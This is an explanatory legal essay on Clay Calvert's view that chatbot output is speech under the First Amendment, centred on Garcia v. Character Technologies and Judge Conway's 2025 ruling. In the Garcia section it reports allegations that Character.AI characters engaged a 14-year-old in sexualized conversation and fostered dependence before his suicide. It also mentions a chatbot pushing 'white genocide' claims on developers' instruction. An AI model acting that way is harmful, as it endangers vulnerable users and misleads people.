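# Clay Calvert on whether generative AI output is speech under the First Amendment

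## Who Clay Calvert is and the legal question at issue

Clay Calvert is an American media-law scholar who argues that the words a chatbot produces are speech under the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that forbids government to abridge "the freedom of speech." A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Character.AI runs on a large language model, software that learns patterns from large amounts of text and composes each reply on the spot. The result is machine speech, meaning words that no human wrote or chose one by one. American free-speech law developed around people, publishers and film studios, and how far it extends to machine speech is unsettled. The first court to face the question was a federal trial court in Florida, according to Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*. In May 2025 the court put off deciding whether a chatbot's words are speech,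 and Calvert thinks it should have ruled that they are.

Calvert has a law degree from the University of the Pacific and a doctorate in communication from Stanford. He spent more than a decade at the Pennsylvania Center for the First Amendment and then directed the Marion B. Brechner First Amendment Project at the University of Florida, where he is now professor emeritus. In the First Amendment Encyclopedia entry *Clay Calvert*, Hudson (2017) ranks him among the country's most prolific scholars in the field. He has written or co-written more than 150 law journal articles, on subjects from broadcast indecency to revenge pornography, and a widely used undergraduate textbook, *Mass Media Law*. Since June 2023 he has been a nonresident senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. He had published more than 150 columns there by August 2026, according to his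 official University of Florida biography, *Clay Calvert*.

### What the First Amendment restrains

The First Amendment restricts the government and mostly doesn't cover private action, so a company usually raises no constitutional question when it deletes a customer's post or trains its chatbot to avoid a topic. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), a guide for members of Congress, counts as government action statutes, prosecutions, the policies of public institutions and less formal official acts.

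Courts that award damages also belong on that list, and they may matter most for chatbots. Even when one private person sues another over speech, a judge applies the state's law and the state enforces any order to pay. The Supreme Court has treated such awards as government action since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a libel case.

An old case about a mushroom guide shows how this works outside libel. Readers who fell gravely ill after relying on the book sued its publisher, and the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher liable. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* quotes the judges' worry that liability "could seriously inhibit those who wish to share thoughts and theories." It also cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. In many such cases, the defendant has reason to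 make the same argument, that a damages award would punish speech.

### Coverage and protection

Everyday talk about "free speech" often confuses two legal questions. The first is First Amendment coverage, which is whether something counts as "speech", so that a court must apply free-speech law to it. The second is protection, which is whether the government may still punish or restrict something that counts as speech.

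According to the Congressional Research Service, the First Amendment covers the written and spoken word, photographs and videos, the acts of making and distributing them, an editor's decisions about what to carry, and conduct that communicates a message, such as burning a flag in protest. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a ruling Calvert relies on heavily, the Supreme Court held that video games are covered too. The First Amendment does not cover ordinary conduct, even when expression happens nearby. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court saw no First Amendment problem when New York State officials used a public health law to close an adult bookstore because of prostitution on the premises.

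Most covered speech is also protected speech, which means the government may not punish or restrict it without meeting a demanding legal test. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that targets the content of speech. The government must then prove that the law is the least restrictive means of advancing a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. Restrictions on advertising and rules about the time or place of speech generally face a milder test, intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial or important interest and a law that fits it reasonably closely.

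Some kinds of speech lose protection because of what they are. The Congressional Research Service's *The First Amendment* (2024) gives the list that the Supreme Court generally uses:

- obscenity, a narrow class of sexual material without serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value
- defamation, meaning certain false statements of fact about a person
- fraud
- incitement, which covers advocacy only if it meets the incitement test of *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969): directed to producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it
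- "fighting words," likely to provoke the average listener to retaliate on the spot
- true threats of violence
- speech integral to criminal conduct, such as soliciting a crime
- child sexual abuse material

The Court has narrowed many of these categories over time and resists adding new ones. It declined to add violent entertainment or depictions of animal cruelty. No category covers speech merely because it harms the person who hears it, so a plaintiff who blames a chatbot's words for an injury cannot defeat a First Amendment defense just by showing that the words caused it.

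The First Amendment still limits what the government can do about unprotected speech. Public figures who sue for libel must prove actual malice, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Court struck down a local ban on only those fighting words that insulted people on grounds such as race or religion, because a city may not single out ideas it dislikes, even within unprotected speech.

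### Why so much hangs on the first question

Suppose a state forbids chatbots to discuss suicide with adults. If a chatbot's output is speech, the law restricts speech by topic, and the state must show that a less restrictive measure, such as a notice with a crisis-line number, would not be enough. If the output is not speech, the law resembles a safety rule for an appliance, and a court would ask at most whether the state had a rational basis, meaning a plausible reason, which legislatures nearly always have.

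Whether the First Amendment covers AI output also affects suits for damages. Without coverage, a plaintiff has to satisfy only the ordinary rules of negligence or of product liability, the law that makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries caused by defective products. Calvert (2026) acknowledges in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that if the output is protected, most such claims would probably fail unless the plaintiff can meet the incitement test.

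The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, warns that if AI output had no First Amendment protection, the government could potentially ban chatbots that criticize the administration. That is probably the worst case, not the expected one. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Sunstein (2024) starts from the premise that AI is not human, but finds that restrictions on it may still raise serious First Amendment issues where they affect human speakers, readers or listeners. On that reasoning, a ban on critical chatbots could be challenged as an attack on what citizens may read, even if a court ruled that the output itself was not speech. Such a ruling would therefore leave lawmakers and judges far freer with AI than they are with books or films, though perhaps not as free as EFF fears.

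First Amendment coverage requires a court to conduct a free-speech analysis before it lets a law or verdict stand, but it does not guarantee that the company will win. *AI speech is protected but not immune from liability*, published by AEI, points out that a chatbot's output could still be a true threat or obscenity, in which case the ordinary exceptions apply.

### Whose right it would be

Somebody has to hold the right, and a conversation with a chatbot offers three candidates.

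1. The user, who reads the words. The Supreme Court has long recognized a right to receive speech, apart from the speaker's right to express it, and Calvert (2025), in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, favors this route because it lets a court avoid deciding who or what is speaking.
2. The developer, which built the system. On the developer-speech theory the output expresses the company's own choices, and Bartholdi (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, locates those choices in the selection of training data, the objectives a company sets for the model and the guardrails it puts around it.
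3. The machine itself. The legal scholars Toni Massaro and Helen Norton contend that nothing in existing law "rules out" such rights for a sufficiently complex AI, according to *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024); the Florida court dismissed the idea in a footnote, citing an appeals ruling about a talking cat named Blackie.

A chatbot user can be a speaker as well as a reader, for example when someone has a chatbot draft a letter and then sends it. The lawsuit at the center of Calvert's argument concerns the user as a reader. A teenager talked with a chatbot, and his mother blames both its responses and the way the company built it.

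### The Garcia case

The following account is Megan Garcia's. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida took her allegations as true because the rules required it to at that early stage of the suit. The case settled before a trial could test them.

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people converse with AI "characters," some of them modeled on celebrities or fictional figures and some defined by users, and until August 2024 it carried a rating for ages 12 and up. Garcia alleges that within a couple of months her son had become dependent on it, that he believed himself in love with one character, and that characters engaged in sexualized conversation with him. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed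 anxiety and a mood disorder. He died by suicide in February 2024. (The court's order at one point misprints the year as 2025; the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* has the correct date.)

In October 2024 Garcia sued in federal court in Florida, for herself and for her son's estate. She named as defendants Character Technologies, which runs the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Both founders had developed conversational language models at Google before leaving to start the company, and Garcia alleges that their new product grew out of that work and ran on computing power that Google supplied. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal under which Google licensed the company's model and rehired both men. Google responded that it had neither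 made nor distributed the app.

Garcia's claims included wrongful death, negligence, product liability, intentional infliction of emotional distress and deceptive trade practices. Some of her complaints concern what the characters said. Others concern how the company designed the app: it did not confirm users' ages, gave characters human mannerisms such as stuttering, and offered no way to exclude indecent content. The company can more readily raise a free-speech defense against complaints about the characters' words than against complaints about missing age checks.

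The company raised that defense in January 2025 in a motion to dismiss, arguing that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims. Such a motion is a request to end a lawsuit at the start, and the judge deciding it assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Judge Anne Conway let the suit go forward that May, writing that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech.

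### Where Calvert makes the argument

Calvert has made his case in short policy columns on AEI's website, which lists recent ones as four-minute reads. A column that short can cite the precedents and argue for a conclusion, but it has little room to work through objections as a scholarly article would.

Calvert does not appear to have published a law-review article on whether AI output is speech. His University of Florida biography mentions none, but its list of publications stops at 2020, so the evidence is incomplete. The biography also mentions two longer AEI reports from 2025, one about using language models to interpret legal texts and the other about antitrust law and social media.

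Calvert's older work addresses related questions. In 2013 he published an article on the meaning of "speech" amid changing technologies. In 2020 he published another on speech that urges suicide, focusing on the case of Michelle Carter, whom a Massachusetts judge convicted of involuntary manslaughter over her boyfriend's death. He also filed a friend-of-the-court brief in *Brown*, the video game case, long before he applied that case to chatbots.

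Several columns deal with side issues. Calvert (2025), in *Free Speech Tradeoffs and Roleplaying Chatbots*, sets the interests of the many users against the safety of a few, and AEI's *Letting Tech Companies Assert Their Users' Online First Amendment Rights Is Vital* (2025) explains why a company may need to invoke rights that belong to its customers. In autumn 2026 he wrote about Florida's suit against OpenAI and about a libel claim against Google, and then returned to *Brown* in *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not* (2026). The main argument runs through five columns:

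- May 1, 2024: *Minimal Human Effort and New Speech-Creating Technologies* argues that expression keeps its protection even when a person does no more than type a short prompt to produce it.
- November 12, 2024: *An AI Chatbot and a Teen's Death* takes up Garcia's suit for the first time and predicts that the incitement test will be a formidable obstacle for her.
- February 19, 2025: *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* examines the motion to dismiss and singles out the users' right to receive speech as critical.
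- June 24, 2025: AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) answers its own title with a yes, and sets out where Conway's reasoning went wrong in Calvert's view.
- February 17, 2026: *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* looks past Garcia's case to the newer suits against OpenAI, in which the speech question remains open.

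## Why Calvert says chatbot output is speech, and whose right it is

Calvert built his case for treating chatbot output as speech over several columns. Other free-speech scholars have reached the same conclusion. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, thinks the First Amendment likely protects AI output much as it protects human writing, with the same exceptions. But Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, describes a lively debate in which some scholars reject even the users' claim to protection.

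### How much a person has to do

In 2012 a federal judge in Virginia ruled that clicking "like" on a Facebook page was too slight an act to count as speech. In the case, *Bland v. Roberts*, a sheriff's employee said he had suffered retaliation for liking a rival candidate's page. An appeals court reversed the ruling the next year. The judges reasoned that clicking the button published a statement that the user liked something, and that it was "of no constitutional significance" that the user had clicked a mouse instead of typing the words.

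Calvert finds the same pattern in cases about filming the police. In *Fields v. City of Philadelphia*, a trial judge held in 2016 that recording officers without criticizing them was not expressive. The Third Circuit reversed in 2017. The Seventh Circuit had already explained why in *ACLU of Illinois v. Alvarez* (2012), reasoning that a right to publish a recording would protect little if the state could punish people for making one. Pressing a record button takes little effort, but the video may expose an abusive officer or clear one who is falsely accused.

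Calvert concludes from these rulings that text produced from a short prompt should also keep its protection. The May 2024 column relies on *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), in which Lemley, Henderson and Volokh treat generative AI as another technology that makes speaking easier. They think the rights of the companies that create the programs may also count, but they give more weight to the rights of users, both as speakers and as listeners.

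The precedents settle the point about effort, but they help less with prompts, because in both lines of cases the human chose the content. The Facebook user knew exactly what statement the click would publish, and the person filming chose what to film. A tenant who asks a chatbot how much notice her landlord must give before evicting her chooses the question, but she can't choose the answer because she doesn't know it.

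The recording cases are closer to the chatbot user's situation than the "like" case is, because someone filming an arrest can't know what the officer will do next. But a camera captures what is in front of it, while a chatbot generates a reply that didn't exist before the user asked. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) make the same distinction in *Intentionally Unintentional*. People who record know that the camera will capture whatever they aim it at, but people who write a prompt can't know in the same way what it will produce. Their example is the Google search feature that advised a user to use glue to keep cheese on a pizza.

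Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes a similar point in *AI outputs are not protected speech*. He imagines that Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and that Betty's haiku wrongly puts cream in the traditional dish. The mistake is Betty's, because the haiku is her speech. But if Amber likes the haiku and walks down the street chanting it, the chant is Amber's own speech. The haiku in the example was actually written by GPT-4 at Salib's request.

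The chatbot's account of eviction law is not the tenant's speech, but a letter to her landlord is her speech if she has the chatbot draft it, reads the draft and sends it. Calvert's argument about minimal effort works well for the letter. To cover the account of eviction law, the argument needs support from the rights of listeners, which the May 2024 column mentions only briefly.

A 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University proposes turning this difference into a legal test, borrowed from the US Copyright Office. Courts would ask how much a human contributed to the expression and how predictably the output followed from that contribution. A journalist who uses AI to tighten an op-ed would pass the test, but a campaign operative who has a swarm of AI agents write thousands of attack messages on their own would not. First Amendment law has no settled test of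 this kind.

### Video games and choose-your-own-adventure books

Calvert's argument that the output itself is speech relies on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court reasoned that games communicate ideas through "familiar literary devices" such as characters and dialogue, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world. Calvert argues in the June 2025 column for AEI that chatbot characters communicate ideas in the same ways. Judge Conway cited *Brown* in the *Garcia* case but did not draw that conclusion.

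Calvert says a chatbot's replies are speech, like a book or a film, even though they depend on what the user types. He cites Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion in *Brown*. California had argued that video games raised special problems because they were interactive. Scalia replied that this was nothing new, since *The Adventures of You: Sugarcane Island* (1969) already let young readers determine the plot by choosing which page to turn to. Calvert adds that algorithms have long controlled how a game's characters respond to the player, so a greater role for AI would not stop games from being speech.

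Scalia's answer refutes the idea that a work loses protection when its reader takes part, but it is a much weaker response to the objection that nobody wrote the chatbot's words. An author had finished every page of *Sugarcane Island* before any child opened it, and people also write the if-then rules behind traditional game characters.

Salib illustrates the difference with *Papers, Please*, a game in which the player is a border agent in a totalitarian state. Its creator can let software generate some encounters at random, but has to keep them consistent with the story to preserve the message. The makers of a general-purpose chatbot instead want a system that can talk about nearly anything. GPT-4 can describe the mating behavior of the western corn rootworm, but Salib doubts that any engineer at OpenAI knows anything about rootworms or has a message to convey about them.

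Character.AI falls somewhere in between. People chose its characters' names and personalities, often from existing fiction. Atkinson and colleagues argue mainly about general-purpose models, and they accept that output has a stronger claim to protection the more tightly someone directs the model. *Brown* may therefore fit the app in Garcia's lawsuit better than it fits ChatGPT, though no person wrote the characters' replies.

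The tenant's chatbot also fits *Brown* badly because it gives her information, not a story. Lyons, Calvert's colleague at AEI, points to cases in which courts have protected information such as recipes, instruction manuals and prescription drug prices. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit held that computer code is speech because it can convey information that a person can understand, even though its main purpose is to make a machine work. Lyons argues that if burning a flag can count as speech because it communicates a message, it would be strange to exclude actual words.

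### The right to receive speech

Calvert's case is strongest when it rests on users' right to receive speech. A state that forbade chatbots to discuss eviction, for example, would keep a tenant from reading something she wants to read. Character Technologies had argued that a victory for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive speech, and in February 2025 Calvert welcomed that argument as a way around the question of who is speaking. Conway later agreed that the company could assert its users' rights.

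Calvert had written about this right in July 2024, in AEI's *The Right to Listen* (2024), probably the column that Lyons has in mind when crediting Calvert on the subject. It traces the right to Supreme Court opinions of the 1960s. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, gives a longer list of precedents, which includes these:

- *Martin v. City of Struthers* (1943): an Ohio town arrested a Jehovah's Witness for distributing leaflets door to door. The Court held that each household should decide what to receive, and that the town could not decide for them.
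- *Smith v. California* (1959): a Los Angeles bookseller had stocked an obscene book. The Court would not hold him responsible for the contents of every book in the shop, because he would then stock fewer and the public would have less to read.
- *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965): Americans could not get certain communist publications from abroad unless they returned a postcard asking for them. The Court struck the requirement down.
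- *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969): the Court overturned a man's conviction for having obscene films at home. Barthold admits that the ruling rests partly on privacy.
- *Virginia Pharmacy* (1976): Virginia barred pharmacists from advertising drug prices. The Court held that consumers have an interest in such information.

*Virginia Pharmacy* is the closest case to the tenant's question, because both involve someone who wants a practical fact from a commercial source. *Smith* is relevant to a different objection, which is that a state might argue readers have a right only to whatever is left after it regulates the company. Barthold replies that pressure on a bookseller or an AI company to censor itself ends up censoring the public.

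Calvert's July 2024 column, though, covers *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which social media users unsuccessfully claimed a right to hear people whose posts federal officials had allegedly pressed platforms to suppress. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, called the theory "startlingly broad" and held that the users could not sue because they had not pointed to specific harm. Calvert concluded that the Court had "closely cabined" the right. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay infers that a general right to listen to AI would probably fail too. The tenant would have a better claim than the users in *Murthy*, since she can name the question she asked and the law that kept her from getting an answer.

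A more serious limit of Calvert's shortcut is that a right to receive speech presupposes that there is speech to receive. A court that considers only the user's right can skip the question of who is speaking, but it still has to decide whether text that no human wrote is speech. Calvert thinks it plainly is, because chatbots produce words and ideas.

### Developer speech and machine speech

Calvert says little about the companies' own rights. In the June 2025 column, he notes that humans design and program the chatbots, then sets editorial rights aside because the case depends on the users' rights. In the February 2025 column, he mentions the creators and the chatbot as possible speakers but doesn't discuss them further. That may be a good strategy for winning one motion, but it leaves others to argue that the output is the developers' speech.

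Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, makes this argument at length. He starts with *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which a Supreme Court majority described a platform's choices about which posts to show, and in what order, as protected editorial activity. Barthold concedes that this part of the opinion was not strictly necessary to the ruling, but the Court wrote it to guide the lower courts.

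On this account, an AI company is also an editor. Its model tends to reproduce the slant of its training text, and the company steers the model away from answers such as hacking instructions or harassment. Users rarely notice these choices until they dislike the result. In early 2024, for example, Google's Gemini image generator kept producing images of Asian Vikings and Black Nazis. People blamed Google, which then changed the system.

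In the tenant's case, the developer decided whether its chatbot should answer legal questions or send people to a lawyer, and a state ban would override that decision. But no employee wrote, read or approved the sentence about notice periods.

Salib compares the developer to a parent. A mother may raise her daughter to be kind, but if the daughter then says "I love Aunt Jennifer," that is not the mother's statement, and the mother may not like Jennifer. Salib accepts that training a model might be expressive, but treats the model's outputs as a separate matter. Atkinson and colleagues add that the companies disown the words. Google, for example, tells users that Gemini's suggestions do not represent its views.

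Barthold answers that editors do not have to endorse, or even know, everything they present. In *Hurley* (1995), the Supreme Court protected the organizers of a Boston parade who had combined many groups' messages without editing them. Similarly, Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where his paint would land. Barthold says that if a human made some choice "somewhere along the chain," a court should ask only whether the end product is expressive.

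The comparisons to Pollock and to parades are imperfect. Pollock could look at the canvas before showing it to anyone, but a developer never sees the chatbot's answer to the tenant. The groups in a parade are made up of people with messages of their own, and there is no such person behind the chatbot's answer. The developer theory is therefore most convincing against a law that dictates what a company must train its model to say or refuse, and much weaker when the dispute concerns one particular reply.

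Calvert's argument does not require the chatbot itself to have rights, which would be hard to establish under current law. Salib points out that the Constitution leaves out most of humanity. Belgians in Belgium, for example, have no First Amendment rights, even though they have ideas worth hearing. Giving software these rights would also raise questions that no earlier extension of rights has raised, such as whether a model should vote and how many votes its copies would get. If a state silenced the tenant's chatbot, the tenant and the company might each have a claim, but the chatbot would not.

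### Whether speech needs a speaker

Salib concludes that when a model generates text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating, so the output is not protected speech. Readers still have an interest in the output, which gives them some First Amendment coverage, but Salib argues that this coverage is weak when the source has no rights of its own.

The main authority for this is *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American academics had invited a Belgian Marxist to speak, and the government refused him a visa. The Supreme Court accepted that the Americans had an interest in hearing him but upheld the refusal, requiring little more than a legitimate reason. If courts treated chatbots the same way, a state could forbid them to answer the tenant if it had a genuine purpose, such as protecting tenants from bad legal advice.

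Sunstein, whose view is closer to Calvert's, regards *Kleindienst* as an immigration case with little bearing on listeners in general. Salib has a good reply in *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), which did not involve immigration. Journalists wanted face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners, who had no right to give them, and the Court again deferred to the government.

*Lamont* is the best precedent on the other side. An act of Congress required Corliss Lamont to send in a postcard if he wanted an issue of the *Peking Review*. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda*, this was the first case to hold definitively that listeners have rights independent of any speaker's. The publisher was in China and, on Salib's own account of the law, had no First Amendment rights. Yet the Court struck down the act over a burden as small as sending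 a postcard, which is hard to square with the idea that listeners on their own get only weak protection.

Salib reads *Lamont* as a case about privacy, because the postcard requirement forced dissidents to identify themselves to the government. That was surely part of the problem, but the Court also described the requirement as a limit on "the unfettered exercise of the addressee's First Amendment rights," which supports the broader reading.

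Atkinson and colleagues raise an objection that *Lamont* does not resolve. They argue that speech requires a human who intends to communicate. A black armband worn in protest is speech, but scraps of the same cloth on a factory floor are not. In their view, a language model intends nothing, so its output is not speech and users have no right to receive it. Similarly, a city can remove a rock from a park even if someone finds a profound message in its shape. Some of their supporting claims are out of date, including the claim that generative AI cannot make significant innovations. The argument does not depend on those claims, because it concerns a model's lack of intent rather than its abilities.

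Barthold admits that people wrote the *Peking Review* to persuade its readers. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes that the other leading right-to-listen cases also had human speakers, and that one court has refused to recognize a right to listen to captive rhesus macaques. *Lamont* therefore applies to a source that has no rights, but a court would have to extend it to cover a source that is not a person.

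Lyons thinks the search for a human speaker is a "misguided side quest," since the First Amendment already protects corporate, anonymous and fictional speech. But people write a corporation's advertisements, and an anonymous pamphlet has an author even if nobody can name them. These examples show that a court need not identify an author to protect speech, but they don't show that speech without an author is protected.

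Barthold's reply is better because it starts from the reason for protecting readers. The Supreme Court has said that the First Amendment serves to widen the range of ideas the public encounters, apart from the speaker's interest in self-expression. If the danger is that officials will decide what people may learn, the tenant faces the same danger whether a lawyer or a model wrote the answer. This is also why the rock and the macaques are poor comparisons. Removing a rock does not stop anyone from learning how eviction works. Salib himself grants that people can benefit from a chatbot's words much as they do from a foreign academic's.

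Even Atkinson and colleagues would have courts apply a weak version of intermediate scrutiny to limits on AI output, because those limits could stifle what users go on to say themselves. Calvert's critics thus accept that a court should examine a ban on the tenant's answer, and disagree with him mainly about how strictly. The right to receive speech is a good argument for that examination. But Calvert needs a further argument to show that the state must meet the strictest test when no person wrote the words, and he doesn't make one in either of his 2025 columns on *Garcia*.

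## The Garcia ruling and Calvert's objections to it

Judge Conway did not decide how strict a test the government must meet, because she did not find that the First Amendment covered the AI output in the first place. The free-speech part of the *Order* (2025) from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida takes up about eight of its 49 pages. She accepted the company's argument about whose rights it could invoke, but was not persuaded that those rights were at stake.

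### How Conway reasoned

Character Technologies relied on its users' right to receive speech. Garcia answered that the company could not invoke other people's rights. Ordinarily a litigant may do that only if it has a close relationship with the people who hold the right and something hinders them from defending it themselves. Courts relax the rule for sellers. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, and the Supreme Court allowed a beer vendor to argue that the law discriminated against young men. Conway treated Character Technologies like the vendor because Garcia's suit would restrict what the company could supply to its users.

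She added in footnote 8 that a chatbot is not a "person" and so has no protection under the Bill of Rights, though nobody had argued that it did. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2025), a free-speech group, complained in a brief that the footnote misstated the issue. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, calls the footnote a strawman in a blog post, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. The footnote doesn't weaken Calvert's argument, because it relies on the ruling about Blackie the talking cat. As Dobson Santiago (2026) points out in *The Listener's First Amendment*, the judges in that case denied rights to the cat without considering whether a person who wanted to hear it had a claim.

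Conway then required the company to show that the output was "protected speech." Strictly, she didn't need to require that much, and the rest of her analysis deals only with whether the First Amendment covers the output.

The company started from the statement "speech is speech" by the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court above Conway's. It compared its characters to the computer-controlled characters in video games and to people talking on social media. Conway replied that "Defendants fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech." She wanted to know how the output resembled games and social media, because the Supreme Court had given reasons for protecting each. The Court had reasoned in *Brown* that games communicate ideas through devices such as dialogue and plot, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* that combining other people's posts into a single product is itself expressive.

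Conway concluded from these cases that speech must be expressive. Garcia had argued for a stricter requirement, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. She said the company had to show an intention behind the words, while the company maintained that a court need not look for an intended message in "pure speech." Conway agreed with the company that courts devised the intent test for conduct, such as burning a flag. But she reasoned that since the test is meant to determine whether conduct is enough like speech, speech itself must be expressive too. This reasoning is sound, but it leaves open who has to be expressing something, and whether it is enough that a reader finds ideas in the text.

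Conway turned for an answer to Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*, a challenge to Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. Barrett wrote separately about situations the Court had not decided. If people at a platform choose to exclude a view and build an algorithm to remove posts that support it, the algorithm carries out their choice. She thought the answer might differ for an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also asked whether "a human being with First Amendment rights" has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave a large language model to determine what is hateful.

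Conway found Character.AI's output "more akin to the latter at this stage of the litigation." She applied the concurrence to the facts only in that sentence. She was therefore "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech," and she cited another Florida decision in which a judge facing unsettled law had declined to dismiss claims while the case was "in its infancy."

### What the press made of it

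Many accounts misreported this refusal to decide as a decision. Courthouse News' *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025) reported that Conway had said large language models "are not speech," and quoted Garcia's lawyer, Matthew Bergman, calling the order the first ruling "that AI chat is not speech." Maruccia's *Judge rules AI chatbot in teen suicide case is not protected by First Amendment*, on the technology site TechSpot, made the same mistake, as did NetChoice, a technology trade group that opposed the order. The Associated Press' *In lawsuit over teen's death* (Payne, 2025) more carefully reported that Conway had rejected the company's arguments "at least for now."

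If Conway had held that the output was not speech, the company would have lost its First Amendment defense. Instead, it could raise the defense again at summary judgment, after the two sides had exchanged evidence. Goldman supposed that the defense lawyers would read "at this stage" as an invitation to do so. The company still had to keep fighting claims that a ruling in its favor might have ended. Calvert reports the order accurately. In his June 2025 column for AEI, he quotes the words "not prepared" and warns about what would follow if Conway "later concludes" that chatbot output is not speech.

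TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, had filed a brief supporting Garcia that urged Conway not to dismiss the suit before the parties had developed a factual record. Whether she was right to wait depends on what makes words speech under the First Amendment. If coverage depends on how much human choice went into the output, evidence about how the company trained and instructed its characters would matter a lot. If the text only has to convey ideas to a reader, Conway already had what she needed, because the complaint quotes the conversations.

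### Whether Barrett's question fits generated text

Calvert objects that the concurrence is "solo" and "speculative." Goldman says it "isn't the law," and FIRE adds that Barrett said only that the First Amendment implications "might" be different. These points are true, but Conway called the passage "instructive," not binding, and she had no binding precedent on AI output to follow. The fact that one justice left the question open is reasonable support for leaving it open, though it would be poor support for a holding that AI output is not speech.

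Calvert also objects that Barrett was writing about social media feeds, where a platform sorts posts that other people have written, while Character.AI produces new words. He thinks this difference makes the concurrence irrelevant. It could just as well count against him, because every ordinary post in a feed has a human author, however the platform ranks it, and a chatbot's reply has none. If using a model to sort posts raises a doubt about human expression, using one to write the words should raise at least as much.

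The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), another digital-rights group, joined EFF in tracing where human choices enter a chatbot. CDT and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) starts with ELIZA, an early program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote as a set of rules. When a user typed "my mother," ELIZA asked about other family members, but "my father" led to questions about the father himself. Weizenbaum had decided what kind of answer each phrase would get, though he could not foresee every reply, because the program often quoted the user. In a modern chatbot people make more choices, most of them further from any particular sentence:

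- Developers select the training text, and their employees often label it.
- They write a specification of what the model should and should not say. OpenAI's version of April 2025 rules out detailed steps for illicit or dangerous activities.
- Reviewers rate draft answers by the company's criteria. A company could tell them to prefer plain language, or to prefer answers critical of abortion.
- Standing instructions, called system prompts, give the chatbot a role or push a topic. According to the brief, X's chatbot kept raising "white genocide" in South Africa because programmers had told it to.
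- Users give instructions of their own, such as a request for a polite email to a noisy neighbor.

Barrett's distinction works reasonably well on this list. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a weapon because its developer wrote that rule, it carries out a human choice, much like the algorithm in her first example. The replies Sewell read in his last conversation are different. According to Garcia, the company chose to give its characters human mannerisms, but nothing in the order suggests that anyone there chose the words of those replies.

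FIRE denies that this matters. It argues that developers do not "hand the reins" to a model, because they have trained it to evaluate information and answer as they intend. It cites *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025), in which a federal judge in Illinois applied the First Amendment to video games because their algorithms "generated words and images its human creators intended." That description fits a scripted game better than a language model, whose makers can't know each reply in advance.

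FIRE's better point is that Conway had to take Garcia's factual allegations as true, including that the defendants "design, program, train, operate, and control" all the characters. Garcia even describes the words as what the defendants "said to Sewell." If those allegations are true, more human choice went into the output than Conway allowed for. It was awkward for Garcia to blame the company for words while denying that anyone meant them. The company had the opposite problem, since it wanted free-speech protection for words it had not claimed as its own. Goldman sees an advantage in not claiming them, because a company that has not called itself the publisher can still deny being one in a libel suit.

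Barrett's question therefore applies to generated text when a company claims the output as its own speech. But the answer depends on the chatbot's reply. It may differ between a refusal that the developer wrote into the rules and a line of improvised romance, so a court could not give one answer for all chatbot output.

### Readers' rights and editorial choice

Calvert's best legal objection is that Conway should not have asked about editorial choice. She had just accepted that the company was asserting its users' rights, whereas Barrett was asking whether a platform's owners had exercised their own. If the right belongs to the reader, the absence of a human editor shows only that no editor has a claim, and Conway does not explain why that should defeat the reader's claim.

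She could have said that readers' rights cover only speech, and that words need a human source to be speech, as Atkinson and colleagues argue. But that view needs a defense, especially after *Lamont*, and she gave none. Dobson Santiago would have courts ask whether what reached the user "carried meaning," which they can judge from the output without asking about the mind behind it. Character.AI's dialogue would easily pass this test, and a car navigation system's spoken directions might too. Dobson Santiago accepts that the test needs a limit, because otherwise it could bring free-speech law into the regulation of every product that produces words.

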